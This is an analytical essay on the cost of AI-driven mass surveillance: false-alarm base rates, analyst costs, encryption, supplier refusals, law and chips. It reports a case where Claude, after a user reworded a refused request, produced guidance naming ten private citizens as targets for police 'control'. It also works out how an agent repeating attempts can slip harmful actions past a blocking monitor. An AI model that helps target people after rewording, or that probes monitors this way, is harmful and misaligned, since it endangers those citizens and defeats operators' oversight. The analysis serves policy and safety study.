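Some real base rates are even lower than the one in the example. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 American banks by their lobby group, the Bank Policy Institute, found a median true match rate of 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million, in screening of payments and accounts against US sanctions lists. At that rate, a monitor that caught every true match and had a 0.1% false alarm rate would raise about 2,500 false alarms for every true match.

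The number of false alarms also depends on whether the monitor judges people or individual messages. The example assumes one verdict per person. If 340 million people each send 30 messages a day and the monitor judges every message separately, a 0.1% rate produces about 10 million false alarms a day.

### From flags to analysts

At one hour per flag, checking the 343,000 flags would take about 190 analysts one year. If each analyst costs $100,000 a year, the total is $19 million, which the United States could easily afford once.

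A monitor that looks for people planning crimes has to repeat its search, though. If it sweeps the population every day and its errors fall on different people each time, following up the false alarms alone takes 124 million hours a year. That would occupy 69,000 full-time analysts, about three quarters as many people as the whole Stasi employed, and cost $6.9 billion. Over a year, the monitor would flag 31% of harmless people at least once, or about 104 million people.

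This is close to the worst case, because it assumes that the monitor wrongly flags a new random set of people each day. If it keeps flagging the same crime novelist instead, an analyst can clear her once and the software can ignore similar flags afterwards. If the errors are random, the agency can investigate only people flagged two days in a row. That leaves 340 false alarms a day and still catches 81% of targets who discuss their plans on both days. But it misses a plotter who mentions the plan once a month, so an agency worried about such people has to check single flags.

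The banks' experience suggests that an hour is about right for reviewing a false alarm. According to the Bank Policy Institute, the 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and employed over 14,000 people to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. If those people had only reviewed alerts, each alert would have taken about 1.6 hours. They also had other work, which would lower that figure.

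A flag that looks correct takes much longer to follow up. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* cites another survey by the institute, in which banks spent an average of 21.41 hours on each report they filed, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours. The institute wants lighter rules, so it has a reason to stress the burden, but even its figure would barely change the totals here because so few flags are correct.

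### When checking costs more than reading

Checking becomes the larger expense when the false alarm rate exceeds

> Cost of reading one person's material for a day ÷ cost of checking one flag

An hour of an analyst's time costs about $56. The next table applies the formula to the reading costs from the section on populations, assuming one verdict per person per day.

| What the monitor reads | Reading cost per person per year | Checking costs more if the false alarm rate is above |
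|---|---|---|
| Text | $0.05 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Phone calls | $0.51 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Everything said aloud | $5.70 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Dossier on every person | $65 | 1 in 310 |
| Footage, one frame every ten seconds | $93 | 1 in 220 |

At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, checking alarms costs more than reading the material for text, calls and speech, but reading still costs more for dossiers and footage. If the price of reading footage falls fivefold a year, checking will cost more than reading for footage too in just under a year.

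For text, checking costs about 400 times as much as reading. The thresholds that the United States and the middling state crossed for text cover only the cost of reading. If the United States spent $1 billion, the money left after reading everyone's text would pay for about 9,800 analysts, who could check 48,000 flags a day. To stay within that limit, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than one person in 7,000 each day. With the middling state's $20 million, the limit would be one in 27,000.

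Checking alarms is cheaper where wages are low. In the poor state, where an analyst costs $3,000 a year, a one-hour check costs $1.67. Reading text there still costs more than checking alarms unless the false alarm rate is above one in 12,000.

### Having AI check the flags

AI could also check the flags. The host of Complex Systems says software increasingly passes a flag to a smarter system instead of a person, and that system decides what a person needs to see. If GPT-6.2 Astra reads 20,000 tokens about each flagged person and writes a 1,000-token assessment, a check costs 20 cents. Checking 340,000 flags a day would cost $25 million a year, compared with $6.9 billion for analysts.

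How much work this saves depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose Astra confirms 95% of the real targets it sees, and would wrongly flag 1% of harmless people chosen at random. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it also repeats only 1% of the first monitor's false alarms. But the people it has to judge aren't a random sample. Their messages have already looked like a plot to one model, so they are more likely to look like one to another. If *q* is the share of false alarms that the second reader repeats, then

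> False alarms left = *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* × *q*

| Share of false alarms repeated (*q*) | False alarms left per sweep | Share of flags that are correct | Analysts for a daily sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 3,400 | 46% | 690 |
| 10% | 34,000 | 8% | 6,900 |
| 50% | 170,000 | 1.7% | 34,000 |
| 100% (fully shared errors) | 340,000 | 0.8% | 69,000 |

If the errors are independent, the second reading cuts the staff needed a hundredfold. If half the errors are shared, the agency still needs 34,000 analysts. In the last row, the second reading removes no false alarms and loses 5% of the targets the first monitor found.

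Models can share errors because they were trained on similar text, or because one was distilled from the other. An operator can reduce this overlap by combining different kinds of monitor, as Anthropic does with its probe and language model. Other errors occur because the message is ambiguous. If a man writes that he'll kill his brother on Saturday, he may be making a threat or talking about a tennis match, and a second model that reads only that message has no more information than the first. If a tenth of the false alarms are like this, 34,000 a day will remain no matter how many models read the same messages.

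A second reader is more useful if it gets evidence the first didn't have, such as earlier messages or a tennis court booking. That may add a few cents per flag. If the records don't settle the question, someone has to phone or visit, and cheaper tokens don't reduce that cost.

The operator can measure *q* before relying on a second model. Analysts would check a sample of 1,000 flags from the first monitor, which would take one person about seven months, and then count how many of the false alarms the second model also flags.

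### Suspicious activity reports

Flags can arrive faster than anyone can follow them up, as with the suspicious activity reports that American banks and other businesses send to FinCEN. The host of Complex Systems, who also gave the earlier figure of 4 million reports a year, says 99.99% of them go unread.

The 4 million figure is roughly right. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million. Thomson Reuters gives a little over 4.1 million for 2025, but that excludes follow-up reports on continuing activity, which make up about 15% of filings. Fretto's *SAR Quality* (2019) puts the 2018 total at 2.1 million, so the number has roughly doubled in seven years.

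The 99.99% figure is almost certainly too high, because it would mean that investigators read only 480 reports a year. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that law enforcement agencies opened reports on structuring more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022, through FinCEN's portal alone. Structuring means splitting up cash deposits to stay below a $10,000 reporting limit. Some of those may be repeat visits, and agencies may not read every report they open, but this can't explain the gap between 480 and 450,000.

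No official figure exists for the share of suspicious activity reports that anyone reads. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) quotes GAO's finding that agencies "largely do not collect such data" on how they use bank reports. The closest measurement covers the routine reports that banks file on cash transactions above $10,000. GAO found that agencies had used the portal to open 5.4% of those filed over ten years. Suspicious activity reports are probably opened more often, because somebody has already found a reason to file them.

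A shortage of readers also doesn't explain why reports go unread. If a report averages 750 words, 133 people reading full-time could read all 4.8 million in a year, for about $13 million. Treasury OIG's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) reports that about 49,000 outside users had access in 2019, most through copies of the data in their own agencies' systems. Spending an hour following up each report, however, would take nearly 2,700 analysts and cost about $270 million, close to FinCEN's whole budget of $300 million (Anthony, *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, 2026).

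Agencies mostly use the reports to look up people they already suspect. They searched FinCEN's data 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. According to FinCEN, 88.6% of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened that year had a main subject who appeared in at least one bank report, but only 11.7% began with such a report.

Anthony, a critic of the system at the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that the tax investigators opened 2,631 cases. By FinCEN's percentages, about 275 of those began with a suspicious activity report, or one for every 17,000 reports filed. The total is higher because other agencies also open cases this way. Still, very few reports lead investigators to unknown criminals, even though banks discard most false alarms before filing. At the 19 banks in the lobby group's survey, only 4% of alerts led to a report, and law enforcement asked about a median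 of 4% of those reports, or about one alert in 600.

### Two units that knew whom they wanted

Some state agencies have already used AI for the work that follows a flag. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that replaced many teams of analysts with a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Claude read sources in several languages and filled in templates on each target's links to China, scandals and weak points officials could exploit. The targets included Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups and members of Falun Gong.

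If each investigation used to take an analyst one day, 2,000 a month would have kept more than 100 people busy. The case is therefore good evidence that AI can replace much of the human work of following up, but not that its results are accurate, since Anthropic doesn't report how many of the dossiers were correct. An office with few analysts left is also less likely to notice mistakes.

In Iran, a unit linked to the security services analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. If a tweet averages 50 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read them all for about $16 at its current price, while a person would need about ten weeks. Checking 39 accounts at an hour each takes one person a week. The short list kept the follow-up small, but a list that short can leave out most of the people the unit was looking for, and Anthropic gives no figure for such omissions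 either.

Both units watched communities their governments already distrusted, so their base rates were probably far higher than one in 100,000. The platform in Mali also starts from a chosen person, since it writes a dossier on any phone number an official enters. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Sabin that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The same Iranian organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year, about one in 14,000 Iranians. None of these cases shows that an agency can pick out unknown targets from a whole population.

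### States that don't need to be right

A repressive state might not bother to check its flags. In Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, Penney and Schneier argue that people who fear being watched censor themselves and conform, and that governments often want this. Penney lists uncertainty as one cause of this fear. False alarms add to that uncertainty because nobody can be sure which words are safe.

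Such a state would spend almost nothing on follow-up. Automatically warning all 340,000 wrongly flagged people every day, at one cent each, would cost $1.2 million a year. Most of the harm from the errors would fall on the people who receive the warnings, including fear that no budget accounts for.

Penney and Schneier support their argument with examples, not measurements. In one, cameras in Beijing recognised a man on a blacklist for unpaid loans, and an electronic billboard displayed his face, name and identity number. The case shows a state using surveillance to shame people, but it doesn't show that the state tolerates mistakes, because the system had identified the right man.

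Mistakes also weaken the threat of punishment. People have a reason to obey only if disobedience makes trouble more likely, and in a single sweep it raises the chance of a flag by *r* − *f*. With the example's monitor, a dissenter who writes openly has a 90% chance of a flag on any day, and an obedient person has a 0.1% chance. If errors are independent from day to day, the dissenter is almost certain to be flagged within a year, but about 31% of obedient people will be flagged too. If every flag brought a prison sentence, obedience would offer much less protection over a year than on a single day.

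Fear can also make the monitor less useful, because people who censor themselves stop writing down what they think, and the state learns less about who opposes it. A government that wants a quiet population may accept that, but one that wants to stop a coup has to find particular people and still has to pay staff to check the people the monitor flags.

### False alarms in an AI fleet

In an AI fleet, a false alarm delays or blocks a task. The 100-step task from the previous section costs $4.58 to run on Astra, and GPT-6 Luna can read each step once for 1.4 cents. If Luna wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000, nearly 10% of these tasks will have at least one false alarm. That share is realistic, since the language model that Felicia and colleagues tested on its own wrongly flagged 6% of harmless tasks.

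The cost depends on what happens after the flag. The table assumes that the alarm comes halfway through the task on average.

| Response to a flag | Cost per false alarm | Average cost per task | Share of the task's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocks one action and the agent takes five extra steps | $0.23 | $0.02 | 0.5% |
| Astra reads the record so far | $0.40 | $0.04 | 0.9% |
| Monitor ends the task and the agent starts again | $1.79 | $0.18 | 4% |
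| A person checks for five minutes | $4.63 | $0.46 | 10% |
| A person checks for an hour | $56 | $5.56 | 121% |

Even a five-minute check costs 33 times as much per task as Luna's reading. The 12 million tasks that Meta's staff could have run in 30 days would require about 670 full-time reviewers. If the price of inference fell to a fifth and wages stayed the same, these checks would add 51% to the cost of a task instead of 10%.

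Delay can cost more than the check itself. An employee who sits idle for half an hour while waiting for a verdict costs $28.

Because seriously harmful actions are rare, most flags would be false when monitoring AI agents, just as when monitoring a population. If one task in 10,000 includes such an action and the monitor catches 90% of those, monitoring Meta's 12 million tasks would produce 1,080 correct flags and more than a million false ones. But an operator, unlike a government, can replay a task in a sealed environment to see what the agent was trying to do. Agents also repeat similar tasks, so one correction to the monitor may prevent thousands of false alarms.

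Starting again works only if the alarm was a fluke, because a monitor that misclassifies a normal step in the task will stop the agent there every time. Blocking single actions is cheaper, but it gives a misbehaving agent more chances. If the monitor has an independent 10% chance of missing each harmful action, an agent that makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one past it. An operator can limit that risk by pausing the agent after the second or third block, but this requires more human checks.

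## Whether inference cost is the limit that binds

An agency can run out of analysts to check the AI's flags long before it runs out of money for inference. It can also lack data, legal permission, engineers, chips or a company willing to supply the model. A limit is binding if the agency would monitor more when that limit alone was loosened.

Data, law, money and chips each put a ceiling on coverage, and the lowest ceiling decides:

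> Coverage = the smallest of the share the operator can lawfully obtain, the share its budget covers and the share its chips can process

For an operator that ignores the law, the first share is whatever it can obtain by any means. It still needs engineers and suppliers, because without them it has no working system and coverage is zero at any price.

### How much the budgets cover

The table shows how much of each kind of material the three states in the earlier estimates could pay to process today with 1% of their intelligence budgets.

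| | United States | Middling state | Poor state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Phone calls | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Everything said aloud | 52% | 14% | 0.4% |
| Footage, one frame every ten seconds | 3% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Dossier on every person | 5% | 1% | 0.03% |

The price of inference limits monitoring only if the state could obtain more data than the share the table shows it can afford to process. The United States can afford to process footage from about 3 million of its roughly 100 million cameras. Until the government has connected more cameras than that, a lower price would only let it process more frames from each one. It could also afford to transcribe and read half of what Americans say aloud, far more than it could record. For dossiers, price is a limit only if the government wants files on more than about 15 million people.

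For the poor state, price binds in every row, although switching to the cheapest small model would bring all text within its budget.

A company that monitors its own AI agents already holds the records and can usually read them legally, so its limit is much more likely to be the monitoring overhead.

### Encryption and the cost per person

The text row assumes that the state can read whatever it intercepts. End-to-end encryption prevents this by scrambling a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company that carries the message can't read it, and neither can an agency that taps the network. WhatsApp and Signal both work this way. For these messages, the cost per person has two parts:

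> Cost per person = cost of obtaining readable text + cost of reading it

Without encryption, obtaining messages costs little per person because one tap covers millions of people. With encryption, the agency usually has to get into each person's phone. In 2016, The New York Times reported that the Israeli spyware company NSO Group charged governments $650,000 to break into ten iPhones, plus a $500,000 setup fee. That price is old, but at $65,000 a phone, excluding the setup fee, obtaining one person's messages costs 1.3 million times as much as having a small model read them for a year.

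At that price, $1 billion would pay for hacking about 15,000 phones. Halving the price of inference would save the agency two or three cents per phone. Even if hacking became a thousand times cheaper, breaking into every American's phone would cost $22 billion. The cost per phone might also rise with the number of targets, since a phone maker is more likely to discover and fix a flaw that an agency uses on millions of people.

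But AI makes targeted break-ins easier. Anthropic describes a hacking group, probably Russian, that automated much of its work with AI. The group linked its own devices to victims' WhatsApp accounts and exported their conversations in bulk, without having to break the encryption. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. A separate operation, aligned with the Chinese government, also didn't have to break the encryption to gather messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, which it used to profile Uyghurs in Syria. Both operations had chosen whom to watch.

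Encryption blocks what Schneier calls spying much better than what he calls surveillance. It usually doesn't hide who contacted whom or when, and it doesn't protect the location data that phone apps collect and sell.

Scanning on the device would shift the cost of inference to the phone's owner, who supplies the chip and the electricity. A small model on the phone could check each message before the phone encrypts it. With a model of 1 billion parameters, checking a day's 1,300 tokens of messages and instructions takes about 2.6 trillion operations, or under three seconds on a phone that performs a trillion operations per second.

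| How the agency gets at the text | Cost of access per person | Agency's cost of reading per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping unencrypted traffic | Close to zero once the tap exists | $0.05 |
| Hacking the phone | $65,000 at NSO's 2016 price | $0.05 |
| Scanning on the phone | Close to zero once the phone or app maker cooperates | Close to zero |

Scanning on the phone would therefore remove both encryption and the price of inference as limits, although the agency would still have to check false alarms. It would also require the cooperation of whoever controls the phone's software. In 2021, Apple announced that it would check photos on iPhones against a database of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage. It dropped the plan the next year after protests from security researchers and privacy groups.

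By the test, encryption is clearly the limit on monitoring text in the two richer states. They can already afford to read everything, so cheaper inference would not increase their coverage, but access to encrypted messages would increase it greatly.

### What one consultant built in Mali

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that one person had relied mainly on Claude to engineer a national surveillance platform in Mali. The user was probably an independent consultant working with the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. It runs local models on the state's own machines, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the user's account.

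Claude designed the software but did not do the analysis. The overview states this, although one sentence in the case study seems to describe Claude itself producing dossiers.

Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records. At the operator's request, that requirement was left out of the part of the platform that writes dossiers, so an official can get a dossier on any phone number without showing a court order.

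The price of reading probably wasn't the main obstacle before. Mali has about 25 million people and income of roughly $1,000 per person, much like the poor state in the earlier estimates. That state can't afford a dossier on everyone, but the platform produces them only on request. If a small model is good enough, 10,000 dossiers a year would cost about $13,000 at the earlier estimate of $1.30 each.

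Engineering is more likely to be the binding limit. A team of 20 engineers at $100,000 each would cost $4 million over two years, eight times what the poor state could spend on monitoring in a year. Local wages would be lower, but a poor country may have few people who can build such a system, and an agency that couldn't build one would have little use for cheap tokens.

The Malian case doesn't prove that the agency was short of engineers, because the agency might also have bought a finished system. Anthropic doesn't explain what the agency used before, and companies do sell such products. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, apparently for a surveillance vendor. But a provincial unit linked to Iran's security agencies also used Claude as its engineering department, so AI can loosen the engineering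 limit even if the price of reading never falls.

The court order requirement may also have limited the number of dossiers, since there would otherwise have been less reason to remove it. Anthropic gives no figures for requests before or after the removal, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. The requirement may already have been weak, because the US State Department and Human Rights Watch report that Malian security services have detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists.

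The platform also flags people who use encryption, which suggests that encryption still keeps the agency from reading some of their messages, even though it didn't stop the state from building the platform.

### When a supplier refuses

A company that doesn't want governments to use its model for surveillance can prohibit this use in its contracts. Anthropic did this with the Pentagon, which led to a dispute that is still in the courts.

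The Pentagon used Claude on its classified systems under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, he met Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

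The companies and the Pentagon disagree about whether the restriction was needed. The Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that law and department policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the government wanted Anthropic to let it analyze bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* also treats purchased data as apparently central to the dispute. Anthropic's restriction was narrower than its public image might suggest. Scott also cites a New Yorker story suggesting that the company had accepted the use of Claude on foreign intelligence data that includes Americans' messages.

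The courts have split so far. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under another law because she found the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She also blocked the government-wide ban on the company's products. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's other designation 2–1 (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority called it reasonable to treat a supplier with such restrictions as a risk to military operations, and rejected the claim of retaliation.

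Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel decisions that favoured the executive. Anthropic's cases concern how the government may treat a supplier that refuses, and none of the rulings in them settles whether the disputed surveillance would be legal.

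The Pentagon found other suppliers. According to Lawfare, OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Hegseth's social media post announcing Anthropic's designation. In May the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies to use their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

Some of these companies set their own restrictions. OpenAI states that its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, and it excluded the NSA from the contract. But Axios reported in *AI's mass surveillance problem* that the deal didn't explicitly prohibit using purchased data on Americans, the use that matters most here.

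With this many suppliers, one company's refusal rarely prevents monitoring. If each of eight companies independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all eight refuse is 0.9⁸, or 43%. With an open-weight model, the chance that refusals prevent monitoring falls to zero, because using the model needs no company's agreement. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel expects open-weight models to match the best models of early 2027 by late that year or 2028. If he is right, even a refusal by every leading company would delay surveillance that needs that level of ability by only a year or so. It wouldn't delay flagging text at all, because small open-weight models can already do that.

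Refusal can still make surveillance slower and less convenient. Claude declined to help the Chinese operation in Syria with covert interrogation. It also refused to produce a weekly report for a user linked to Chinese police, but after the user rewrote the request, it produced guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for "control". Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Sabin that some actors switched to open-source models when its safeguards caused them too much trouble.

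Refusing can also be expensive for the supplier. Anthropic estimates its losses from the designation in the billions of dollars. Dwarkesh Patel points out that the US government can also pressure AI companies through permits for the power plants they need, antitrust enforcement and contracts with their partners. A refusal may still influence what other companies and the public consider acceptable, which is the main reason Patel praises Anthropic for refusing.

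### What American law leaves open

The phrase "any lawful use" excludes only what the law prohibits. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, wrote two articles about this in July 2026. The first, *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* in Just Security, explains how agencies buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to make phone companies hand over seven days of a person's location records. In June 2026, *Chatrie v. United States* extended this to much shorter periods, since even a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. Agencies argue that these rulings cover only data they force a company to hand over, so they buy similar data from brokers without a warrant.

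The known data purchases are large. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. The Pentagon doesn't count such purchases as mass domestic surveillance.

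The House passed a bill in 2024 that would have banned many of these purchases, but the Senate didn't take it up, and similar bills are still pending. Under existing policy, each agency decides which purchased data is sensitive and which safeguards to apply. In June 2026 the Trump administration replaced Biden-era rules on national security AI with a memorandum that requires respect for civil liberties but doesn't explain how agencies should ensure it.

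Faiza Patel's second article covers Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the NSA target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The NSA had nearly 350,000 targets under the law in 2025, and it also collects what Americans write to those people. The FBI has searched databases containing this material for information about Americans millions of times, and a court found its violations of the search rules "persistent and widespread", according to Just Security.

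Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, when Congress failed to renew it. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* described a debate over what a lapse would change. The programme has so far continued under approvals that the court gave earlier. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were still pushing on November 20 for renewal before the new Congress began. The lapse shows that removing a legal authority doesn't necessarily stop the surveillance right away.

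The third source of data is collection under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence. Unlike Section 702, it allows bulk collection overseas with no particular target, and no court supervises it. Faiza Patel thinks it almost certainly brings in far more material than Section 702. People outside the United States have even less protection. Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* notes that the US has no binding and enforceable international commitments limiting its use of AI for mass surveillance.

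The law has stopped some mass surveillance, though. After 2001 the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (Schneier and Cohn, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court rejected the legal basis for this in 2015, and that Congress ended the indiscriminate collection later that year. The NSA could afford the programme, since it had run it for more than a decade. But restricting one source of data has less effect when agencies can use another, and the director of the FBI recently confirmed that his agency buys information on Americans from brokers and intends to continue.

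Better models can also weaken a legal limit without any change in the law. The rules on searching Section 702 data apply when an analyst enters an American's name or email address. A model asked who is organising a protest could find the person without anyone typing a name. Intelligence reports also replace Americans' names with labels such as "USP1", and an analyst has to make a formal request to learn the name. According to Faiza Patel, a model could work out the name from the context and leave no record of a request. The test treats each limit separately, so it will understate the effect of AI wherever better models also weaken legal limits.

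### British rules on bulk data

Privacy International reached similar conclusions about the United Kingdom in November 2026. It found that British intelligence agencies appear to use AI to analyse large amounts of public and private data, including to judge people's opinions, map their relationships and predict their movements. The government exempts the agencies from many of the rules that apply to others, and Privacy International concludes that they face few guardrails. Because the agencies do this work almost entirely in secret, Privacy International's evidence is indirect, and it supports the claims about gaps in the rules better than the claims about what the agencies do.

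The law has restricted Britain's intelligence agencies in at least one respect. In 2023 they lobbied to relax safeguards on bulk personal datasets, which hold data about large numbers of people, most of whom are of no interest to the agencies. *UK spy agencies propose weakening safeguards that limit AI training* (Davies and Defer, 2023) reports their argument that the rules placed a "burdensome" limit on their ability to train AI models. The lobbying suggests that the rules did hinder them, although they may only have wanted less paperwork.

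*Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) endorsed lighter rules, subject to conditions, for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Parliament passed a version of these rules in 2024. The change made it easier to train AI on such data, for reasons unrelated to the price of inference.

### Enough chips for most of it

Mass monitoring requires enough chips as well as enough money. The next table estimates how many Nvidia H100s each job would need. It uses the earlier rates of 25,000 tokens a second for a model with 8 billion parameters and 200 hours of speech transcribed per hour. The dossier row assumes a larger model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, and leaves out transcription.

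| What the monitor processes | Chips for the United States | Chips for the world |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 200 | 4,800 |
| Dossier on every person | 16,000 | 380,000 |
| Everything said aloud | 100,000 | 2.4 million |
| Footage, one frame every ten seconds | 400,000 | 9.4 million |

Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. The supply of chips therefore doesn't limit the reading of text. The poor state could read all its people's text with about 15 H100s, and 200 would cost $6 million at $30,000 each. But watching all the world's cameras would take more than half of the world's supply, and chip owners would give up that many only at a much higher price.

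The estimates assume the chips are always busy. People write and talk mostly during the day, so an agency that wants answers at once might need two or three times as many chips. Agencies also need chips in secure buildings, and these can be scarce even when chips are plentiful elsewhere. Privacy International reports that the United States has allocated significant funding to AI chips and data centres, and that Britain contracted with Amazon in 2021 to host its intelligence agencies' data. A shortage of secure chips could delay an ambitious system by a year or two, but it can hardly stop a government from reading text.

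### What is left when reading is cheap

Dwarkesh Patel concludes that once mass surveillance is technically possible, only the political expectation that "this is not something we do here" prevents it. The price estimates support him for text, and the Pentagon's deals support his view that suppliers can't stop a determined government. But he overstates the law when he writes that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with companies, since *Carpenter* protected some of it in 2018. His argument also leaves out encryption, which keeps many private messages unreadable at any price per token.

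Amodei makes a narrower claim, quoted by Axios, that if AI surveillance is legal, it is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. This fits the purchased data well, because each record seems harmless and the law developed when nobody could combine them all. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, disagrees. He considers the department's policy sufficient and blames the dispute with Anthropic on personalities and politics. But the policy protects people less than a law would, because the department can rewrite it.

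People who think the law can still limit mass monitoring want Congress to act. Scott supports two bills that would restrict both agencies' purchases of data and their searches of Americans' messages in foreign intelligence data. Schneier and Cohn point out that governments get most of their mass surveillance data from private companies, so limits on what companies collect would limit governments too. If Congress passed such rules and agencies obeyed them, cheaper inference would no longer increase the amount of this data that agencies read. The phone records programme is evidence that such rules can work, but purchases replaced some of its data, which suggests the rules would have to be broad.

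Monitoring may also be limited by how many people a government wants to watch, since Klein observes that governments mostly use AI against people they already targeted. At the estimated prices, dossiers on the 6,388 people whom the Iranian organisation claimed to have profiled in a year would cost about $8,000 with a small model or $415,000 with a frontier model. A national security service could afford either, so the price of inference probably isn't why the number was that low. But Klein's evidence covers only operations that used Claude and that Anthropic detected, so it would not include a state that reads everyone's messages with an open-weight model on its own machines.
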